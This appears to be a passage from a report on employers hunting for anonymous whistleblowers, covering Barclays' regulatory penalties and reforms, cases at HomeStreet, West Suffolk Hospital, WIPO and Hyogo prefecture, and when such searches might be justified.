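On 18 December 2018 the New York State Department of Financial Services fined Barclays and its New York branch $15 million, about ten times what Staley had lost from the British fines and the pay cut together. The bank paid the fine, so the loss ultimately fell on its shareholders, including the writer of the First Letter, if that person really was one.

The department relied on a general duty in New York banking law, which Hamblin identifies as section 44, not to conduct business in an "unsafe and unsound" manner. It found that Barclays had breached this duty by failing to put effective governance and controls around its whistleblowing programme. Cooley and Robinson point out that New York did not expressly require financial firms to have such a programme. But if a bank had one and its chief executive could override it with a request to Security, the department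 treated that as a control weakness like any other.

The summaries of the order describe the second violation differently. Orrick identifies it as the bank's delay in reporting the misconduct, while Hamblin connects it with the misleading request to the US postal inspector. Both could be right if that request was part of what the bank should have reported.

The New York department had already imposed two consent orders on Barclays in 2015 over its foreign exchange trading. Hamblin writes that the bank afterwards told the department how it treated informants, and according to KYC360, Barclays gave such assurances about its whistleblowing systems twice. Having accepted them, the department had good reason to react when the chief executive did the opposite a year later. Maria Vullo, the head of the department, said its investigation had uncovered actions at the top of the bank that exposed it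 to risk, BBC News reported.

The British regulators have not publicly explained why they took no enforcement action against the bank. Part of the reason may be that their detailed rules on whistleblowing arrangements took effect only after the search had ended. Before that, the FCA had only guidance on the subject, while the PRA required banks to give employees an independent channel for reporting breaches, which Barclays had.

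This cannot be the whole explanation, because the PRA also had a general rule in 2016 requiring banks to have robust governance and sound internal controls, and it could have tried to use that rule much as New York used section 44. The regulators may have given Barclays credit for reporting the search and commissioning outside reviews. They may also have wanted the first case under the Senior Managers Regime to focus on one person's responsibility, since that was the regime's purpose.

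If a regulator fines only the bank, the people who ordered the search may lose nothing. Fining only the chief executive can make the search look like one man's mistake, even though the chief of staff, Security and Compliance all had chances to prevent it. The Barclays case led to both kinds of penalty only because the bank was large enough to have regulators in both the UK and the US.

### What Barclays had to report to the British regulators

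The British regulators imposed special requirements on Barclays, formally at the bank's own request. The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) records that Barclays applied for them after discussions with the regulator, and the bank asked the FCA for nearly the same terms in its *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirements*. The FCA said the requirements were the first of their kind for whistleblowing at any firm it regulated.

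For each of the years 2018, 2019 and 2020, Barclays had to tell both regulators:

- how many whistleblowing cases involved allegations against a senior manager or director, with the name of the accused person, the allegations, who oversaw the investigation and how it ended
- how many times the bank had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, with an account of how it had followed its own policy each time
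- how many people had complained of retaliation for whistleblowing, with the steps the bank took to investigate.

Each case had to come with the whistleblowing team's own records. Those records matter because a summary that managers write afterwards can make events look more orderly than they were.

Barclays also had to supply a signed attestation by 31 March of each following year, with the last due in 2021. The signatory had to confirm that the reports were accurate and complete, and either confirm that the bank's systems had complied with the whistleblowing rules or list every deficiency. They also had to confirm that every senior manager and director had taken whistleblowing training, including how to recognise and respond to a whistleblower's report. This effectively ended the exemption for senior people that New York later criticised.

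The signatory would normally be the bank's whistleblowers' champion, a senior person who oversees the independence of the whistleblowing system. British banks have had to appoint one since March 2016, and Barclays gave the role to Mike Ashley, a non-executive director, that month. Having a champion did not help when Staley later ordered the search, because he told nobody else on the board.

An attestation could make a difference in such a case because champions answer personally to the regulators, and the FCA's version of the requirements obliged the signatory to carry out "all reasonable due diligence" before signing. A sensible champion would therefore ask the head of security every year whether anybody had requested a search. In 2016, people who knew of the search could keep quiet without directly deceiving anyone, whereas under the new arrangement they might have had to lie to a director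 who asked about it.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, if the champion is absent, the head of compliance or an executive director can sign instead, and the wording does not exclude the chief executive. Second, the reports can cover only what the bank knows about. Staley hid his second search from the whistleblowing team, so the team's records for that summer would not have shown it, and only someone who asked outside the team would have found it.

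The PRA said it wanted more than the ordinary rules because whistleblowers who suffer for speaking up can seek compensation only afterwards, which may not reassure someone deciding whether to speak. It also saw a risk that the search would have a longer-lasting effect on the bank's whistleblowing culture. It expressed no view on whether Barclays was likely to break the rules again.

### What changed inside the bank

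Barclays began changing its procedures before any regulator had reached a conclusion. In 2017 it hired the accountancy firm Deloitte to compare its whistleblowing policies with those of other firms. It also asked the law firm Clifford Chance to review how its security office ran investigations and dealt with law enforcement.

According to the PRA, Deloitte found that the bank already had detailed policies and controls, and recommended improvements to some of them. Cooley and Robinson list several things that New York's regulator thought Barclays had done well, including a dedicated whistleblowing team, a policy on anonymity, and a scheme that placed senior managers in the compliance department for three months. On paper, then, the system was fairly good both before and after the search, so other companies can take little comfort from the quality of their written policies.

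The later changes correspond quite closely to what went wrong in 2016:

| What went wrong in 2016 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Senior managers circulated a letter that had not come through the hotline | New procedures recognise that a concern raised outside the official channels may still be whistleblowing |
| Staley, whom the letter criticised, had a copy within two days | New procedures aim to keep a report from the person it is about |
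| Security searched for the writer on Staley's word | The bank changed how it oversees its security office and added controls to preserve anonymity |
| Directors and top managers did not have to take the training | The bank had to attest each year that all of them had taken it |
| Regulators heard of the search months after it ended | The bank had to report every attempt to identify a whistleblower |

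Of these, the rule about keeping a report from its subject would probably have helped the most. If Staley had never held the letter or its envelope, he would have had much less to give Security. He might still have learned that the letter existed, since directors wanted his answers to it, but he would have had to ask Compliance for the evidence.

The change to Security is the hardest to judge. The PRA says Clifford Chance made recommendations about the security office's policies, dealings with other departments and outside bodies, case management and training, and that Barclays changed how it oversaw the office. The PRA does not say whether a security officer must now refuse a request from the chief executive until Compliance confirms it in writing. General improvements to training and oversight might not have stopped the second search, but such a rule would have.

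According to Orrick, New York's December 2018 order also required Barclays to write a plan for improving compliance with the whistleblowing programme and its oversight. The bank had to give the department a list of all whistleblower complaints since January 2017, all attempts to identify whistleblowers, and all reported or proven retaliation. Beyoud reported that the department would oversee the bank's whistleblowing functions as part of the settlement.

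Because New York's list started in January 2017, it covered the period between the board's discovery of the search and the first of the British reports. Neither set of reports went back further. The published terms did not require Barclays to find out whether anyone at the bank had searched for a whistleblower before 2016, a natural question given how easily Security began its enquiries.

### The 2019 New York guidance

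On 7 January 2019, less than three weeks after announcing the fine, the New York department issued guidance on whistleblowing programmes to every institution it regulates. According to Orrick's *NYDFS issues whistleblowing program guidance and best practices* (2019), the guidance applied "regardless of industry, size, or number of employees". All institutions were supposed to consider the same principles, but the department accepted that a programme should suit the firm's size, geographical reach and business.

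The department set out ten elements of an effective programme. In Cooley and Robinson's summary they are:

1. clear and consistent reporting channels
2. protection of anonymity
3. procedures for managing conflicts of interest
4. adequately trained staff to handle investigations
5. established procedures for investigating
6. established procedures for following up valid complaints
7. protection against retaliation
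8. confidential treatment
9. appropriate oversight
10. support for the programme from the top of the organisation.

Most of these would appear in any guide to whistleblowing. The third is less common and bears directly on what Staley did.

The guidance also defines whistleblowing broadly. LexBlog's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Guidance on Whistleblowing Programs* quotes the definition in full. It covers information or concerns from "one or more individuals or entities", whether or not they work for the firm, and includes unfair or unethical conduct and anything that may affect the institution's reputation. Under this definition, Staley could not have argued that a shareholder's letter about a hiring decision fell outside the policy.

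The definition could still cause trouble because it requires the reporter to reasonably believe that the conduct is wrongful, and nobody can ask an anonymous writer what they believe. An executive who is sure that a letter is malicious could argue that its author had no such belief, so the letter is not whistleblowing and a search for who wrote it is allowed. Staley reasoned in much the same way. A firm can prevent this by treating every anonymous complaint as whistleblowing until someone independent of its subject decides otherwise, which is roughly what the Barclays whistleblowing team already did in practice.

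The guidance created no express legal duty to have a programme. It may still carry weight, because the department had just shown that it could treat weak whistleblowing controls as unsafe and unsound banking. A firm that ignored the guidance and then had a scandal would struggle to argue that it had not known what the department expected.

### Whether the changes worked

There is little public evidence on whether whistleblowing at Barclays changed after Staley's search. The best source would be the reports that Barclays had to send to the British regulators, especially the number of allegations against senior managers, since a search like Staley's is most likely to deter such allegations. But the published requirements did not oblige anyone to publish the reports, and Barclays stated in its application that they might contain confidential information. The PRA said it would review the requirements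 after 12 months. Neither its notice nor the FCA's announcement gives a baseline figure for the years before the search.

Companies often publish how many concerns their staff raised in a year and what share were anonymous. Even figures for several years before and after 2016 would help less than one might expect.

A rise in the total number of reports can mean that staff trust the system more or that there is more wrongdoing to report. At Barclays, it could also reflect only a change in what the bank counts. From September 2016, the rules protected reports from outsiders, and the bank's new procedures recognise concerns raised outside the official channels. Both changes would tend to raise the total even if nobody behaved differently.

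The anonymous share is even easier to misread. Suppose people at a bank raise 250 concerns in a year, 100 of them (40 percent) anonymously. Then they learn that the chief executive has been trying to identify an anonymous letter writer, and half of those who would have written anonymously keep quiet. The next year the bank receives 200 concerns, 50 of them anonymous. The share has fallen to 25 percent, and the bank could present this as a sign that staff now feel safe enough to sign their names.

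A report of no attempts to identify whistleblowers would be welcome but hard to interpret. Managers may have stopped searching or become better at hiding it, and in a normal year there may have been no attempts to find. A regulator could learn more by checking the security office's log of requests, because a search has to leave some trace with the people who carry it out. A confidential survey, which would also include people who had decided not to report a concern, could ask employees whether they would report a senior manager and whether they believe the bank would try to identify them.

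## Hunts at a US bank, an English hospital, a UN agency and a Japanese prefecture

Investigators have reconstructed four other searches in some detail: at HomeStreet, a Seattle financial company; at West Suffolk Hospital in England; at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks; and in the government of Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan. Of the four employers, only the Hyogo government found the author.

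The evidence varies in quality. HomeStreet settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Outram interviewed at least 45 people about West Suffolk, including the suspects and the executives who pursued them. For WIPO, outsiders have had to rely mostly on a short summary and a heavily redacted report. In Hyogo, a panel of lawyers reached clear conclusions, which the governor disputes.

### HomeStreet's questions about who had talked to the SEC

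HomeStreet already knew which employees had complained internally. Between 2006 and 2008 it had made about 20 fixed-rate commercial loans and paired them with swaps, contracts meant to offset changes in the loans' value when interest rates moved. HomeStreet could use an accounting treatment that made its reported income steadier as long as a quarterly test showed that changes in the value of a loan and its swap roughly cancelled out, with a ratio between 80 and 125 percent. When a pair failed, treasury staff adjusted an input until the pair passed. They made 64 of these adjustments between 2011 and 2014, according to the SEC's 2017 settlement order, *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen*.

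In October 2014, three treasury employees refused to make any more adjustments and told human resources. They and an executive the SEC calls Executive A then took the matter to senior management. The board had a special committee investigate. HomeStreet accepted that the adjustments were wrong and publicly disclosed the errors that November. By the end of June 2015, all three employees and Executive A had left the company.

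In April 2015, the SEC's enforcement staff asked HomeStreet for documents about the accounting. HomeStreet assumed that somebody had gone to the regulator. But the company had published the errors itself five months earlier, so SEC staff could have read about them, and there may have been no whistleblower to find.

A senior executive asked the last of the three employees still at the company whether he had told the SEC. When he said no, the executive asked if he knew who had. At the employee's exit interview, another senior executive said he believed he knew who had "done this" to the company. That executive then asked Executive A whether he was the whistleblower and, if not, who was. Executive A said he wasn't and didn't know.

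The search became more coercive after Executive A left. SEC staff wanted information from him, so he hired a lawyer, and HomeStreet agreed to advance his legal costs within 20 days of receiving each bill. In October 2015, the bills for July and August were still unpaid. HomeStreet's lawyer told Executive A's lawyer by telephone that the company had questioned whether a whistleblower would be entitled to the money. In an email on 23 October, HomeStreet's lawyer offered to drop the question if Executive A stood by his statement that he had not triggered the investigation and his lawyer confirmed knowing of nothing that contradicted it.

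Executive A's lawyer refused, replying that a threat to withhold fees from someone for talking to the SEC would "almost certainly violate" the SEC's rules. HomeStreet's lawyer asked for an assurance twice more on 27 October and got none. The company paid the bills in full the next day. HomeStreet also paid the legal costs of several other witnesses without asking any of them for an assurance.

Executive A's lawyer had Rule 21F-17 in mind. Its first paragraph forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule does not mention searches, but because it prohibits creating an obstacle, the SEC does not have to show that the employer identified, punished or silenced anyone. In this case the SEC said it knew of nobody who had held back from contacting its staff. It still found that HomeStreet had impeded communication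 by trying to identify the suspected whistleblower, including by suggesting that a whistleblower might have to pay his own legal costs.

The word "including" implies that the SEC objected to the search as well as to the threat over fees. It is less clear that questions alone would have been a violation. An employer could argue that asking questions stops nobody from calling the SEC, and that it has a legitimate interest in knowing why a regulator is investigating it. HomeStreet said it had searched to understand the nature of the SEC's inquiry. Because the company settled, no court tested either argument, and the SEC's findings do not bind anyone else.

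HomeStreet's explanation is weak. The SEC had asked for documents about hedge accounting, so the company knew what the inquiry was about, and it had already investigated the subject itself. By learning that Executive A had contacted the SEC, the company would have found out whom to blame but little more about the inquiry.

In January 2017, HomeStreet agreed to pay $500,000 to settle charges of inaccurate books, inadequate accounting controls and a breach of Rule 21F-17. The last charge covered both the search for a whistleblower and HomeStreet's use, at least twice, of severance agreements in which departing employees gave up any reward the SEC might pay them for information. The SEC set a single penalty and did not publish how it was calculated. The treasurer paid a separate $20,000 penalty, but only for the accounting, so it doesn't show how much of HomeStreet's penalty was for the search.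 HomeStreet therefore paid at most $500,000 for the search, and probably a good deal less.

No individual paid a penalty for the search. The SEC did not name the executives who asked the questions or say whether they were involved in the accounting, so outsiders cannot tell whether the executives were looking for someone who had accused them. The company's lawyer was in a good position to tell them to stop, but instead asked for the assurance three times.

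The SEC has not said how it learned of the questions, but it was already investigating, and HomeStreet was questioning people whom SEC staff might well want to interview. Most employers who search for a whistleblower are harder to catch. The settlement did little about future searches. HomeStreet had to tell the former employees who had signed the severance agreements that they were free to report to the SEC and collect a reward, but the only term that covered searching was a general order not to break the rule again.

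### Fingerprints and handwriting at West Suffolk Hospital

The West Suffolk search grew out of an argument among senior doctors. In November 2017, a consultant anaesthetist with back pain gave himself two drugs intravenously while responsible for an anaesthetised patient. Management learned of it in March 2018. The medical director and the director of workforce met him once and let him continue working without restrictions, before speaking to the witnesses or arranging a check on whether he was fit to work. Several senior anaesthetists objected, including one whom Outram calls Dr C.

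In October 2018, the widower of a patient who had died at the hospital received an anonymous letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff". During the patient's surgery, someone had connected the wrong fluid to a line in her artery. The writer blamed the anaesthetist, who they said had previously injected himself while in charge of a patient, and alleged "a big cover up".

Only some of this was true. The anaesthetist had injected himself, but a coroner's inquest later confirmed that he was not personally responsible for the fluid error. The hospital had also told the family about the error. All the staff Outram interviewed thought it reprehensible to send such a letter to a bereaved man. The hospital's executives therefore had some reason to be angry, but much less reason to assume the author knew which parts were false.

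The widower gave the letter to the police. The hospital learned of the letter in December, when a senior nurse phoned him about the hospital's report on his wife's care. The director of workforce and the chief operating officer then led the search for the writer.

They began with 201 people who had opened the patient's electronic records. They cut the list to 131 and wrote to all of them, including doctors who had treated the patient, to ask why they had looked. They then cut it to seven, using three criteria: whether the person lacked a clear reason to open the records, whether they knew about the matters in the letter, and whether a colleague had named them when explaining their own access. Nobody could explain to Outram how these criteria reduced 131 people to seven.

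The second criterion was of almost no use in finding the writer, since most people in the operating theatres had heard something about the anaesthetist's self-medication, though it picked out those who had complained about it openly quite well. Four consultants remained suspects despite giving legitimate reasons that the hospital could verify, and three of them had raised concerns about the self-medication. Staff could reasonably have concluded that raising a concern under their own name would make managers suspect them the next time an anonymous letter arrived.

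The executives asked all seven for fingerprints, although the police had already confirmed there was no evidence of a crime. One consultant agreed, and the hospital ruled that person out. The other six refused, and the hospital warned them in writing that failing to give a reason could be "evidence which implicates you". If one person wrote the letter, at least five of the six refusals came from people who had not written it, so a refusal was very poor evidence of guilt. Nobody Outram interviewed knew of any other investigation in England's health service in which fingerprints were requested.

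The handwriting evidence was no better. In January 2019, before anyone had agreed to give a sample, the hospital sent an expert an envelope that the director of workforce had found on her desk. She thought it had contained a petition about junior doctors' pay. The expert said there was too little writing to analyse. The director then considered sending a sample of Dr C's handwriting, but accepted colleagues' advice that this might reflect badly on the hospital.

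Six months later the expert received samples from five suspects and concluded that one of them had "more likely than not" addressed the envelope. That was the fourth of five levels on the scale the expert used, below conclusive, very strong and strong evidence. That suspect hired a second expert, who challenged the conclusion.

Nobody had told the first expert that the five came from a pool of 131. If one person in twenty has handwriting as close to the envelope's as this suspect's, about six or seven of the 131 would match. The chance that at least one of five people would match would be more than one in five, even if none of them had anything to do with the letter. A comparison with five samples can therefore look persuasive while being weak evidence of who wrote the letter.

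Dr C suffered most. In July 2018, before the anonymous letter was sent, she wrote in confidence to the hospital's chair about how executives had dealt with the anaesthetist. The chair passed her email, without asking her, to the chief executive, who used a meeting about it to raise complaints about her conduct. Those complaints led to a formal disciplinary process in March 2019, and the hospital later added an allegation that she wrote the anonymous letter. She became seriously ill and was on stress-related leave for about six months. The hospital dropped the process about 20 months after it began. Outram could not establish who wrote the letter but said she believed it was not Dr C.

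Most of the people who might have stopped the search did not know about it. The chief executive told the chair that the investigation would use biometric data, but nobody told the full board. Most of the non-executive directors learned of the fingerprint requests from the national press in December 2019. The medical director did consult an outside service that advises on concerns about doctors, but gave it incorrect information. He also wrongly told it that Dr C had opened the patient's notes without a legitimate reason, though he said he had not known this was untrue.

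Employees eventually went outside the hospital, to the health service's national whistleblowing team and to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals. In January 2020, the commission lowered its rating of the hospital's leadership two grades, from "outstanding" to "requires improvement", and reported that some staff did not feel able to raise concerns without fear. Outram's review, which the government requested, came out on 9 December 2021 (NHS England, *West Suffolk Review published*, 2021), more than three years after the letter.

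The review was advisory, so Outram could criticise the executives but not punish them. Most of those she interviewed said they could not imagine asking for fingerprints again. Craig Black had become the hospital's interim chief executive by the time the review appeared. He apologised to the affected staff and families in the West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's *Response to independent review findings*, and said the hospital had appointed two new "guardians", staff whom others can approach with concerns.

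### DNA from staff belongings at WIPO

The WIPO case concerns anonymous letters about Francis Gurry, a senior official who was a candidate to lead the agency in 2007 and became its director general in 2008. The Register (2015) describes the letters as complaints, while other reports call them threatening. If they contained only threats, the police had a good reason to look for the writer, and the case is not really about whistleblowing. But even threats would not have justified secretly taking employees' belongings.

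Somebody did so in late 2007, according to a summary of the later UN investigation. William New (2016), in *Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct At WIPO*, reports that the items carried the DNA of three employees, who had not consented, and that the Swiss police received the items for testing. Intellectual Property Watch's *Gurry Speaks On Allegations For First Time As WIPO Members Discussion Actions* (2016) puts the number of employees at two. The tests did not identify who wrote the letters. New calls the tests inconclusive, and The Register says the police told the employees that their DNA did not match that on the letters.

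Two former colleagues later accused Gurry of involvement. Miranda Brown, his former strategic adviser, raised the matter in a complaint to a UN labour tribunal in February 2014. James Pooley, one of his deputies, made a complaint two months later that also covered a computer contract. Gurry denied any part in collecting the samples. The UN's investigation department, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, took up the case in 2015 and finished its report in March 2016.

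In the summary that New obtained, the findings about the DNA were these:

- "Unidentified persons" took the samples.
- There were strong indications that Gurry had a direct interest in the outcome of the analysis.
- There was no evidence that he was involved in taking the samples.
- There was no evidence that he tried to suppress an investigation.
- There was no evidence that a settlement with an employee who had complained about him broke WIPO's rules.

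The investigators therefore did not find that Gurry ordered or took part in the collection, and they did not establish who did. Some of his supporters said the report had cleared him. New (2016), who had seen a redacted copy, called the finding inconclusive in *Gurry Off The Hook, Investigation Ends, WIPO Says*, because the investigators had not ruled out Gurry's involvement but lacked the evidence to establish it. That is probably the fairer description. Interest in a test result is weak evidence of stealing the sample, since a person who had received anonymous threats would want to know what the police had found.

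According to Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award*, the Swiss police probably knew who had handed over the items but refused to cooperate with the investigators. Without their help, the investigators could neither confirm nor refute the central accusation. One sample also contained the DNA of a UN security employee, who denied taking it. Gurry told the investigators that he "simply did not have any authority" over WIPO's security staff.

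They did find that Gurry had influenced the computer contract process in favour of one bidder, though they found no evidence that he gained from it. Their conclusion that his conduct "may be inconsistent with the standards expected" of WIPO staff concerned the contract, not the DNA.

WIPO's member states had to decide how to respond to the report, but most of them struggled to get it. Under the agency's rules, it went to the chairs of two member-state bodies "for any action deemed appropriate". On 5 August 2016, they decided to close both matters without further action. At a meeting the next month, Pakistan's delegation complained that ambassadors could read the report only after signing confidentiality agreements and giving up their phones.

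WIPO's *Report adopted by the Coordination Committee* (2016), the minutes of that meeting, shows that member states were sharply divided. The United States spoke for 13 countries that wanted a usable copy of the report and better rules for investigating senior officials. Pakistan said many questions about the DNA remained unanswered because people had not cooperated with the investigators. Singapore, China, Russia and others supported the decision to close the case. Mongolia went further and said there was no evidence that Gurry had done anything unlawful or irregular. WIPO's legal counsel advised that its rules gave member states no way to review the chairs' decision.

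Gurry told the delegates that the member states had run the whole process and that any suggestion that he or his staff had resisted it was unfounded. He asked who had gained from a case that had lasted two and a half years. His point was fair, since an accused person also benefits from a quick and credible answer, but the delay also meant that member states re-elected him for six years, in May 2014, before the UN investigated.

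WIPO (2016) announced that on 7 October 2016 its member states had unanimously agreed to end their discussions and work on the agency's rules for procurement, oversight and whistleblowing. Nobody disciplined Gurry. Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Members Work To Toughen Up Procedures For Investigations Of High-Level Officials* (2016) reports that the proposed changes would make investigations of senior officials more independent and their documents more confidential. At the September meeting, Germany had identified a more basic problem, which was that every internal office where a WIPO employee could report retaliation, including the ethics office, answered to the director general.

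WIPO paid a six-figure settlement to an employee whose DNA had been taken, and promised not to move her away from Geneva without her written permission. In return, she withdrew a criminal complaint and several internal ones. Gurry disputed that the settlement's main purpose was to keep attention away from the DNA case. The United States also withheld 15 percent of its contribution in 2015 and 2016 because it thought WIPO protected whistleblowers poorly, but this had little effect because WIPO earns most of its income from patent fees.

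Pooley told a US House of Representatives hearing in 2016 that Gurry had retaliated against him for his report. The UN's published conclusions do not establish whether Gurry did.

### The search that found its author in Hyogo

In March 2024, a senior official in Hyogo's government sent the media and others a document accusing the governor, Motohiko Saito, of harassing staff and other misconduct. The government identified the official within days.

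Yasutaka Katayama, then the deputy governor, later testified under oath to a committee of the prefectural assembly. According to the news report *Hyogo Governor Told Deputy to Identify Whistleblower*, he said he had received instructions on 21 March to investigate thoroughly who had written the document and why. He checked staff members' work emails, identified the official and questioned him on 25 March.

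This is the clearest conflict of interest of the four cases, because the document accused the same person who wanted to identify its author. The instruction is also unusually good evidence of purpose, because Saito's deputy understood from the start that he had to find out who had written the document, whereas employers often say they came across the author while investigating the allegations.

Katayama, the prefecture's second most senior official, could have objected. He testified that he did not know the whistleblower law protected the person he was looking for. If so, he ran the search without checking whether it was lawful, and a short conversation with a lawyer might have stopped it.

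During the search, officials also found private information about the author on a government computer. In April 2024, the head of the general affairs department, Chiaki Inomoto, showed printouts of it to three assembly members and explained them. The Japan Times reported that a panel investigating the leak concluded that Inomoto had very probably acted on instructions from Saito and Katayama. Saito denied giving such instructions.

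As the leak illustrates, an employer that reads someone's files to find out whether they wrote a document also sees everything else in those files, and can use it to discredit them. Details of the person's private life then draw attention away from the allegations.

The author died in July 2024, and Katayama resigned later that month. In November, voters re-elected Saito as governor. They knew about the accusations, but the panel of lawyers that examined the search did not report its findings until four months after the election.

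The six-member panel reported on 19 March 2025 that the prefecture had broken the whistleblower protection law by identifying the author. It called Saito's involvement "extremely inappropriate", according to Jiji Press' *3rd-Party Panel Criticizes Hyogo Govt for Identifying Whistleblower*. The assembly's committee had already concluded that the prefecture's actions were very probably illegal. The panel also found that the author's punishment, which The Japan Times (2025) describes as a punitive dismissal, was invalid. It upheld some of the harassment accusations, but news reports differ on whether it confirmed six cases or ten.

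A search for a whistleblower could be illegal even before Japan banned such searches outright, probably because the older law already required large organisations to have measures for protecting whistleblowers. In Friday Digital's *PC Leak Controversy*, Professor Okuyama explained that an organisation had to repair the damage if somebody tried to expose a whistleblower. But the law had no effective criminal penalties, so the police could do nothing about a breach. Okuyama said in 2025 that Hyogo had still not taken the required steps.

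A week after the panel reported, Saito apologised to prefectural staff for "causing discomfort and burdens". Later the same day he told reporters that the search had been appropriate and was not illegal. An employee deciding whether to report something would probably pay more attention to his defence of the search than to his apology.

The prefecture suspended Inomoto for three months over the leak, and Saito said he would consider measures against himself, including a pay cut, Friday Digital reported. In March 2026, prosecutors decided not to charge Saito, Katayama or Inomoto, according to Jiji Press' *Hyogo Governor Not Indicted over Info Leak Case*. They cited insufficient suspicion for Saito and Katayama. They suspended prosecution in Inomoto's case, which in Japan normally means that prosecutors think they have enough evidence but choose not to bring a case. The decision concerned the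 leak of private information, so it does not contradict the panel's finding that the search was unlawful.

### The searches compared

Hyogo's officials identified the whistleblower in about four days using the most ordinary method, reading email on their own systems. DNA tests, fingerprints and handwriting analysis identified nobody. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would make sense. Physical evidence is useful only if the employer has something to compare it with, whereas an employee who writes or discusses a report on a work account may leave their name attached to it.

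The table adds the Barclays search to the four others.

| Employer | Who ordered the search | Method | Author found? | How it came to light | Consequences for those responsible | Consequences for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2016 | The chief executive, whom the letter criticised | Tracing a postage purchase with a US postal inspector's help | No | An employee raised a concern, probably in another anonymous letter | Fines of £642,430 and a £500,000 pay cut; he kept his job | $15 million fine in New York; special reporting duties in Britain and New York |
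| HomeStreet, 2015 | Unclear; senior executives and the company's lawyer asked the questions | Questioning staff; seeking a denial before paying legal fees | No, and there may have been no whistleblower | Probably through the SEC's existing investigation | None known for the search | $500,000 for the search, severance terms and accounting together |
| West Suffolk Hospital, 2018–2019 | Two executive directors led it, with the chief executive's knowledge | Access records, interviews, fingerprints, handwriting | No | Staff complained to national health bodies, then the press reported it | Criticism in an advisory review | Lower leadership rating; public apology |
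| WIPO, 2007 | Nobody has established this | DNA from employees' belongings | No | Former colleagues of Gurry made complaints in 2014 | No discipline for Gurry, whose involvement the UN did not establish | Six-figure settlement with one employee; review of its rules |
| Hyogo, 2024 | The governor, whom the document accused, according to his deputy's testimony | Reading staff email, then questioning the author | Yes | The assembly took sworn testimony, and a panel of lawyers investigated | Governor re-elected before the panel reported; another official suspended for three months over the leak | Panel found that the prefecture broke the whistleblower law |

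## Deciding whether a search for the author can be justified

Employers who look for the author of an anonymous report can usually give a respectable reason. Staley said he was protecting a colleague, West Suffolk's executives began with a possible data breach, and HomeStreet said it wanted to understand a regulator's inquiry. Such reasons are not always pretexts, but most of them justify responding to the report, which an employer can usually do without knowing who wrote it.

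Whether a search is justified depends partly on what the employer would do with the name. The search is an attempt to suppress the report if managers would ask the author to stop, but it may be necessary if the police would use the name to prevent an attack. An employer that can't say how it would use the name probably has no good reason to look for it.

### The reasons employers give

Malicious falsehood attracts the most sympathy as a reason to search for the author. An anonymous lie can wreck a career, the victim cannot confront the accuser, and a liar who gets away with it may write again. Staff would also struggle to accept a rule that protected every author, whatever they wrote.

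But an investigator can clear the accused person without knowing who wrote the letter, by establishing that a payment never took place or that the accused was abroad that day, and telling everyone who received the letter. Finding the author adds only the chance to punish them and perhaps to prevent a second letter. Searching also harms honest reporters, who cannot be sure that managers will believe them. A false statement can also be an honest mistake. The West Suffolk letter was partly wrong, but its author may well have believed it. An employer should therefore search on this ground only after somebody independent has found that the author lied.

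A threat of violence or a demand for money is a better reason to search, because such a letter is dangerous whether or not its allegations are true. The police should normally conduct the search. They can obtain evidence that an employer cannot, and they have no interest in punishing the author for the report. But they need an accurate description of the letter, and the US postal inspector who helped Barclays did not get one. If the police find no crime, the employer no longer has this reason to search. West Suffolk asked staff for fingerprints after the police had told it that they had found no crime.

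Some writers warn in their letters that they will go to a regulator or a newspaper if nothing happens. They usually have a legal right to do so, though managers may well read the warning as blackmail.

After a breach of patient or customer privacy, the employer may have a duty to tell the people affected, notify a regulator and prevent a repetition. It can hardly do this without checking who opened the records. The people who opened them are also the most likely to have written the anonymous report, so even an honest inquiry into the breach produces a list of suspects. The employer can limit the damage by giving the inquiry to a data protection officer who has no part in handling the report. Managers need to know whether anyone opened records improperly and whether the officer has fixed the weakness, but they do not need the list of suspects.

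Theft of trade secrets raises a similar problem, and the losses can be large. The most important facts are whether the secret helped to show that the allegation was true and who received it. The *Whistleblowing Handbook* (2026) from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, which oversees the country's whistleblower law, warns whistleblowers against including trade secrets unrelated to the allegation, as well as patients' names and medical histories. The law itself does not count a message to a competitor as whistleblowing. A formula sent to the company's own chair has not left the company, and one sent to a safety regulator has gone to someone whose job may require seeing it. Evidence that a rival has the formula would justify investigating how the rival got it, rather than who wrote the report.

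### Whether a message would do instead

Employers often genuinely need more facts. An anonymous letter may allege that "the figures for the northern plant are wrong" without giving a year or a product. An investigator who could talk to the author for ten minutes might save weeks of work, and if the allegation concerns a physical danger, the delay could matter.

The investigator needs to talk with the author, but can do so without knowing the author's name. The Consumer Affairs Agency suggests asking the author to write from an email address that does not identify them, using an outside intermediary who withholds the name from the employer, or setting up a dedicated chat system. With any of these, the investigator can ask for details such as the year and the product, and the author can decide how much to reveal.

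A paper letter with no return address is harder to reply to. The employer can post a general notice telling staff how to add anonymously to an earlier report, although the author may not see it or may suspect a trap. A notice that describes the allegation is more likely to get a reply, but it also warns the accused. Staley asked about replying to the letter writer only after the search had failed. Compliance should have raised the question in June, before anyone considered tracing the envelope.

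If the investigator cannot reach the reporter, they can still examine records and interview people about the events. If that also fails, the employer may have to close the case. The Consumer Affairs Agency accepts that an employer can have a good reason not to investigate when it cannot reach the reporter and so cannot easily check the facts. A serious danger is different, but the employer should deal with it first, for instance by stopping the machine.

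### What the malice exception at Barclays required

Barclays' policy in 2016 allowed a search only after the whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. According to the PRA, this was the policy's only exception to protecting anonymous whistleblowers, and it let the bank identify and discipline the person. In practice, Compliance decided whether there were grounds for a search and directed any work that followed.

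An investigation of an anonymous allegation can end in roughly four ways, and only one of them satisfies the exception.

| Finding | What the investigators have established | Could Barclays search? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | The allegation is true | No |
| Unsubstantiated | They do not have enough evidence to support the allegation | No |
| False but honest | The allegation is untrue, but the author may have believed it | No |
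| False and malicious | The allegation is untrue and the author acted in bad faith | Yes |

An unsubstantiated allegation lacks sufficient evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose a nurse reports that a colleague is stealing drugs, and the stock records for that month are missing. For the exception to apply, an investigator would have to show that the colleague took nothing, and then that the nurse had acted in bad faith.

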